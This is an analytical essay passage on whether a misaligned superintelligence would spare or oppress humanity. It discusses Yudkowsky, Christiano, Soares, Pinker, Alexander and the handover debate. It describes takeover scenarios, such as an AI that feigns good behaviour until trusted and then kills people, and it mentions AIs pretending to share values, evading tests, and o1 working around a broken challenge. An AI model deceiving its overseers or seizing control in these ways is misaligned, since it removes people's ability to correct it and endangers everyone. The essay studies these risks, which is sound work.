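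Yudkowsky argues that even if an AI were content with a few gigawatts, as many people are content with much less than they could get, the company that made it would consider it a failure and build another. Companies want AI that solves hard problems, and training a system to solve them also trains it to persist. His example from 2024 was OpenAI's model o1, which was given a security challenge that was impossible because the target program had failed to start. The model found a way to start the program itself and get the answer from it. He adds that a lazy AI might build an energetic one to do its work, and that if an AI had a hundred different desires, one without a limit would be enough to make it want all the sunlight.

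These replies work well against the idea that every superintelligence would be easygoing, but they are weaker as predictions about any particular one. An AI that wanted only to do today's task well, and did not care what happened next year, would have little reason to surround the Sun with solar panels. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's introduction to the subject, argues that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, and the wrong ones. The danger described here also requires those goals to be far-reaching.

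### What is left of fear

An AI that people could still retrain, switch off or replace with a rival would have reason to fear them. It could respond by attacking them or by behaving well until they relaxed.

*AI 2027*, a forecast published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, describes the second response. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks such forecasts are absurd, quotes its grimmer ending at the start of his essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). In that ending, a superintelligence cures most diseases and ends poverty while it waits for its makers to believe they have given it the right goals. It then spends about three months building factories and solar panels around people, decides that those who remain are "too much of an impediment", and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

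In this story, the AI behaves well at first because it fears people. Fear doesn't explain why it later kills them, since by then they can no longer resist. It kills them because they are in the way. For months it builds around them, until it wants the remaining space. Those months resemble the peaceful avoidance that Brennan-Marquez found between most species.

Even after taking over, a superintelligence could have one security reason to act against people, because they might build another superintelligence that could threaten it. It could prevent this without killing anyone, by taking over the chip factories and monitoring what people did with computers. But if it gave their welfare no weight, it would choose whichever method was most reliable and took the fewest resources, and that might be killing them.

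The AI would also have to keep the restrictions in place. Its power would be secure partly because people could not build a rival, so it would always gain some safety from restricting them. It would stay secure by continuing to deny people a freedom they now have, whereas in the fear argument an agent first becomes secure and then enjoys that security.

### Seventy-seven dollars

In September 2024 Yudkowsky replied to people who want AI developed as fast as possible and who argued that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would not bother with the Earth. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers only a tiny part of the sky. With r as the Earth's radius and d as its distance from the Sun, the share of sunlight that hits it is

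πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d²

The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, given its radius of 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun of 150 billion metres. An AI that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose only that share of the energy.

Yudkowsky compared asking a superintelligence to spare Earth's share of sunlight with asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77.18, which is the same proportion of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford to send you the money, but he will not, because being rich does not make him want to. Yudkowsky's point was that a powerful mind will not give up even a small part of its wealth for a purpose it does not care about. He was not claiming that Arnault never does any good.

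One weakness of the comparison is that Arnault cannot treat such a request as a single case. If he gave $77.18 to everyone on Earth who asked, it would cost him about $620 billion, more than three times his fortune. The AI would have only one Earth to spare, but it would also have other uses for the same energy. Arnault's fortune would pay for about 2.2 billion purposes at $77.18 each, and there are far more possible purposes than that. The small amount of sunlight Earth needs would therefore help only if sparing Earth already mattered to the AI.

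Trade would not solve the problem. Economists since David Ricardo have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because each can specialise in the goods it gives up the least to make. Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but points out that it shows only that trading is better than not trading, not that it is better than taking the other side's land.

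Suppose a patch of sunlight supports work worth 100 if machines use it and work worth 1 if a person does. The person needs 0.9 of that 1 to stay alive. The AI can get at most the remaining 0.1 by trading with the person, which is better than leaving the person idle, but it gets 100 if it takes the sunlight. American farmers faced a similar choice once they had tractors, and most stopped keeping horses.

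How much an AI would give up by sparing the Earth depends on how far it expands. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If the AI eventually used them all, the Earth's sunlight would be about one part in 200 billion billion of its energy. At the beginning, however, its factories would be on the Earth, and working around people might slow it down. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that the part of the universe we could ever reach shrinks by roughly one part in five billion a year, as space expands. An AI that wanted all of it would lose far more from a year's delay than from leaving the Earth its sunlight. That loss would still be a tiny share of the total, and an AI with even modest concern for people would accept it.

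### A very slight kindness

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks a superintelligence might care enough to spare Earth a little sunlight. He argued this in a 2023 exchange with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, and people returned to the argument when Yudkowsky wrote about sunlight. Christiano accepts that a superintelligence could have the wrong goals and take control, but he doubts that it would care nothing about what existing people want.

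Christiano's evidence is that humans, who have many other aims, collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on protecting weaker creatures' preferences. A millionth is about 2,200 times the share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth. An AI that learned from human writing and was then trained to be considerate might pick up at least a little of this concern, even if that training failed in other ways. Christiano did not find this very reassuring. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11%.

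Yudkowsky expects some kindness to be fairly common among evolved creatures, but he puts the chance of it in AIs trained by present methods at nearly zero. He thinks people became kind through a long series of evolutionary accidents, and he sees no reason to expect machine learning to repeat them. Christiano replied that this shows only that human kindness is weak evidence about AI. He argued that concluding the chance is nearly zero also requires assuming that hardly any other process produces kindness.

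They disagree partly because they imagine different failures. If developers aim at human values and get a distorted copy, some concern for people may survive. If training produces a goal unrelated to the intended one, and the AI only pretends to share our values, there is no reason to expect it to care about people. Training recent models on the ethical reasons for declining to do harm sharply reduced how often they did harm, which gives Christiano some support. That support is limited because nobody has seen what such a model would do with secure power, and because a system that can imitate the whole range of human writing has learned from cruel people as well as kind ones.

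The human example also raises a problem for Christiano's argument, because many people who care a little about hens still buy caged eggs. An AI could likewise be slightly kind to people but have a stronger interest in them that leads it to harm them. The argument works only if the AI's kindness outweighs every other use it has for us, as well as the value it would get from the sunlight it leaves us.

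Competition among AIs could also remove any slight kindness they had towards people, just as cousin_it expected competition among rulers to favour those who cared least about ordinary people. A patient AI might avoid this by competing ruthlessly now and being generous once it had won. People would not survive that long, so they could benefit only if the AI had kept records from which it could revive them. An AI with no rivals would escape this pressure, and so might a group of AIs that could make binding agreements.

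### What a slightly kind AI would preserve

Soares made a different objection, using fish as an example. He might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but he would rather spend it on satisfying them in a way that eventually led the fish to grow wiser and learn about friendship, because he values such things. So even a kind person may not want to leave weaker creatures as they are, and an AI with strange values might want to improve us in ways we would hate.

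Christiano agreed that an AI might care about people in a way that conflicted with their wishes, but he rejected the inference that an AI whose values differ from ours would not care about us either way. Soares and Yudkowsky reject Christiano's premise that a trace of human-like concern would probably survive in the AI. Soares also doubts that such a trace would amount to respect for what living people want.

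An AI's concern for humans would have to be quite specific to protect us. People have short-term desires, considered opinions and ideals they fail to live up to, and an AI that wanted to satisfy "human preferences" would have to decide which of these to count. It might decide that what matters about a person is a pleasant state of mind, and fill space with copies of one blissful moment. An AI that cared nothing for us would have no reason to make those copies and would just use our atoms.

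Keeping people alive with the least possible energy would also differ from leaving the Earth alone. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. In the table, the Sun's output is about 380 trillion trillion watts, and the last column applies the same proportion to Arnault's fortune.

| What the AI provides | Share of the Sun's output | Out of $170 billion |
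|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that now reaches Earth | 4.5 parts in ten billion | $77 |
| 48 kilowatts for each person | one part in a trillion | 17 cents |
| 100 watts for each person | two parts in a million billion | a thirtieth of a cent |

A trillionth of the Sun's output would give each person 48 kilowatts, about twenty times what people use on average today and probably enough to grow food under lamps. But an AI that gave up only that much could not let normal sunlight reach Earth. Everyone would have to live in enclosed habitats, and forests, oceans and wild animals would freeze unless the AI cared about them separately. At 100 watts per person, there would be no energy to spare for growing food in the ordinary way, so the AI would have to feed people directly or change their bodies.

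Even an AI that spared the sunlight might take away many other things. Suppose it thought that free people with computers had a one in a million chance of building a rival that would seize half of its resources. Its expected loss would be half a millionth of its resources, about 1,100 times what it would lose by sparing the sunlight. An AI that cared about people enough to accept the smaller loss but not the larger one would leave them the sunlight and take away their computers. They would live, perhaps comfortably, under permanent surveillance. This is oppression by the definition used here, and it would result from a very small remaining fear combined with very little kindness.

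### Witnesses and buyers

A superintelligence might spare people because of how others could respond if it didn't. It could meet aliens who disliked what it had done to its makers. It might also suspect that it was in a simulation built to see how it would treat a helpless species. Some writers have proposed that if humans get a superintelligence that shares their values, they should promise to run such simulations and reward the AIs that behave well. An AI with the wrong goals then could not be sure that its victory was real.

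Because the AI would lose so little by sparing Earth's sunlight, even a very slight suspicion that it was being tested would be reason enough to do so. Suppose a tester would reward mercy with 1% of the resources that the AI now controls. The AI would do better to spare the light if it put the chance of such a tester above about one in 22 million.

But the AI would also have to consider testers with other preferences, who might reward it for using all the sunlight or for sparing beetles. It would need a reason to think that testers who favoured people were more likely, or offered more. Soares has argued that humans should not expect to survive merely because a clever AI understands the advantages of cooperation, since people who have lost control have nothing to offer in return and no way to check that the AI has kept its side of a bargain. He thinks an AI might store records of human brains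 in case aliens wanted to buy them. The people recorded would survive in a sense, but the buyers would decide what happened to them.

If caution about witnesses did save people, it would be because the AI believed, rightly or wrongly, that somebody could still punish or reward it. The German patients were briefly safer for a similar reason, when their government worried about public opinion. An AI that became certain it was alone would lose this motive, so the argument is least reassuring when the AI's power is most secure.

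### Pinker and Alexander on the wish to dominate

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten* and co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at one in five to one in three. In September 2026 he challenged Pinker to a public debate about it. Pinker declined because he thinks such contests reward clever put-downs more than truth (Pinker, 2026, *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*). The two exchanged long essays instead.

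In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argued that people who fear a conquering AI confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and does not determine the end. In his view, human reasoning comes with a desire to dominate rivals because it evolved through competition, and an engineered system need not have that desire. A commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* recalled that Pinker had accused his opponents in another debate of projecting a "will to power" onto software.

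This is a good argument against expecting an AI tyrant that enjoys obedience, because it removes the dominance motive, one of the few reasons a secure agent might have for deliberate cruelty. But Alexander's fear does not depend on that motive. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in Rand's voice, describes Alexander's position as the belief that a machine can have goals its builders did not intend. The AI in *AI 2027* wants room for its factories and shows no interest in dominating people.

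In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) begins his reply by noting that each generation of models has been more intelligent than the last. He sees no reason why the improvement should stop just before the human level, and he says his argument requires nothing more of the word "intelligence". He and Pinker can therefore agree that greater intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and still disagree about the danger.

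If intelligence does not determine an agent's goals, as Pinker argues, it does not make the agent kind any more than it makes it ambitious. A superintelligence without the human urge to conquer might also lack the human pity that Hume relied on to protect the defenceless creatures in his example.

Pinker has a separate reason for dismissing an AI that turns people into paperclips, an idea his open letter calls preposterous. In *Enlightenment Now* he argued that a system brilliant enough to rearrange matter would not be stupid enough to misunderstand what its makers had asked for. It probably would understand, but the replays of Claude Mythos 5's attack on the software maintainer suggest that it might not care.

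He is more convincing when he says that engineers develop technology step by step and test it as they go. If they do this well, nobody will build a secure agent with dangerous goals. That would be the best outcome, but we still wouldn't know how such an agent would treat people if the testing failed.

### Letting a trustworthy AI govern

Alexander fears an AI with the wrong goals, but he would accept government by one with the right goals. In his October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*, he separated two ideas that critics often combine. Parekh (2026) summarises the distinction in *AI*, the first part of a newsletter series. *Successionism* is the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at the expense of human interests. *Handoverism* is the view that humans should put their own interests first, but might serve them best by putting trustworthy AIs in charge. Alexander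 rejects successionism and finds handoverism plausible.

Of the several versions he describes, he seems to prefer one he calls "God", in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it shares their values, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Their ruler would be secure and rich, like Herd's, but they would also have a protection missing from the earlier cases, because the AI would have passed every test of goodwill that people could devise.

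In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer who quotes this passage, objects that even a kind ruler could leave people as "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they could not decide. She doubts anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. She also asks how people would remain useful to one another, and when most of humanity would have agreed to any of this.

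Elon Musk has said that humans will be "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence, according to a news report quoted in *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The comparison illustrates Teslo's worry, because a Labrador with a good owner is safe, well fed and loved, but the owner decides where it lives, whether it breeds and when a vet should end its life. The owner need not fear or dislike the dog to make these decisions without its consent.

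Alexander could reply that an AI with the right values would know that people want a say, and would let them run most of their own affairs. If so, Teslo's objection applies mainly to an AI whose values people had got slightly wrong. Her doubt about testing then becomes the important one, particularly since recent models often detect when someone is testing them.

The writer Jack Despain Zhou denies that there are right values for the AI to have. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), he describes every person and every society as a coalition of conflicting wills. He argues that no arrangement can satisfy all of them, so "a permanent peace means permanent losers", who would be right to reject it.

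Suppose two peoples claim the same holy city and the AI awards it to one. It could compensate the losers generously and prevent any bloodshed, which human governments have often failed to do. But under human governments the losers can hope to win an election, persuade the other side or outlast it. Under an AI with secure power, they could change the decision only by changing the AI's mind. Zhou's objection is strongest for disputes like this, over things the AI cannot make more of. It is a much weaker reason to refuse an AI that cured diseases or ended hunger, since one person's gain there need not be another's loss.

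How people came under the AI's rule would affect how it had to treat them. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, notes that the public strongly dislikes handover, although Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports it. If a few companies put an AI in power anyway, a large population would want it gone from the start. The AI would have to either let them remove it or stop them, and by stopping them it would begin to oppress them, even if it did so gently.

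Mowshowitz shares much of the critics' dislike of a handover but thinks their alternatives are worse or would soon collapse. He argues that people might keep control of superintelligent systems for a while, but he knows of no stable way to do it. The only plan he considers better is not to build superintelligence at all. A benevolent AI could still be the best remaining option for people who would otherwise live under an indifferent AI or a vindictive human.

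*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* considers whether an AI might give power back. It uses the term *trust handoff*, from Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of *AI 2027*, for a situation in which AIs could do us great harm and we trust them not to. The AIs might return control once they had met some limited goal, or because they could not make sure that more capable successors would be trustworthy. They might also discover that their values were wrong and be honest enough to step down. The post therefore advises people to keep their decision-making institutions intact in the meantime. A parliament that had kept its members, staff and habits could take over again quickly, but it could not force an AI with secure power to give it up.
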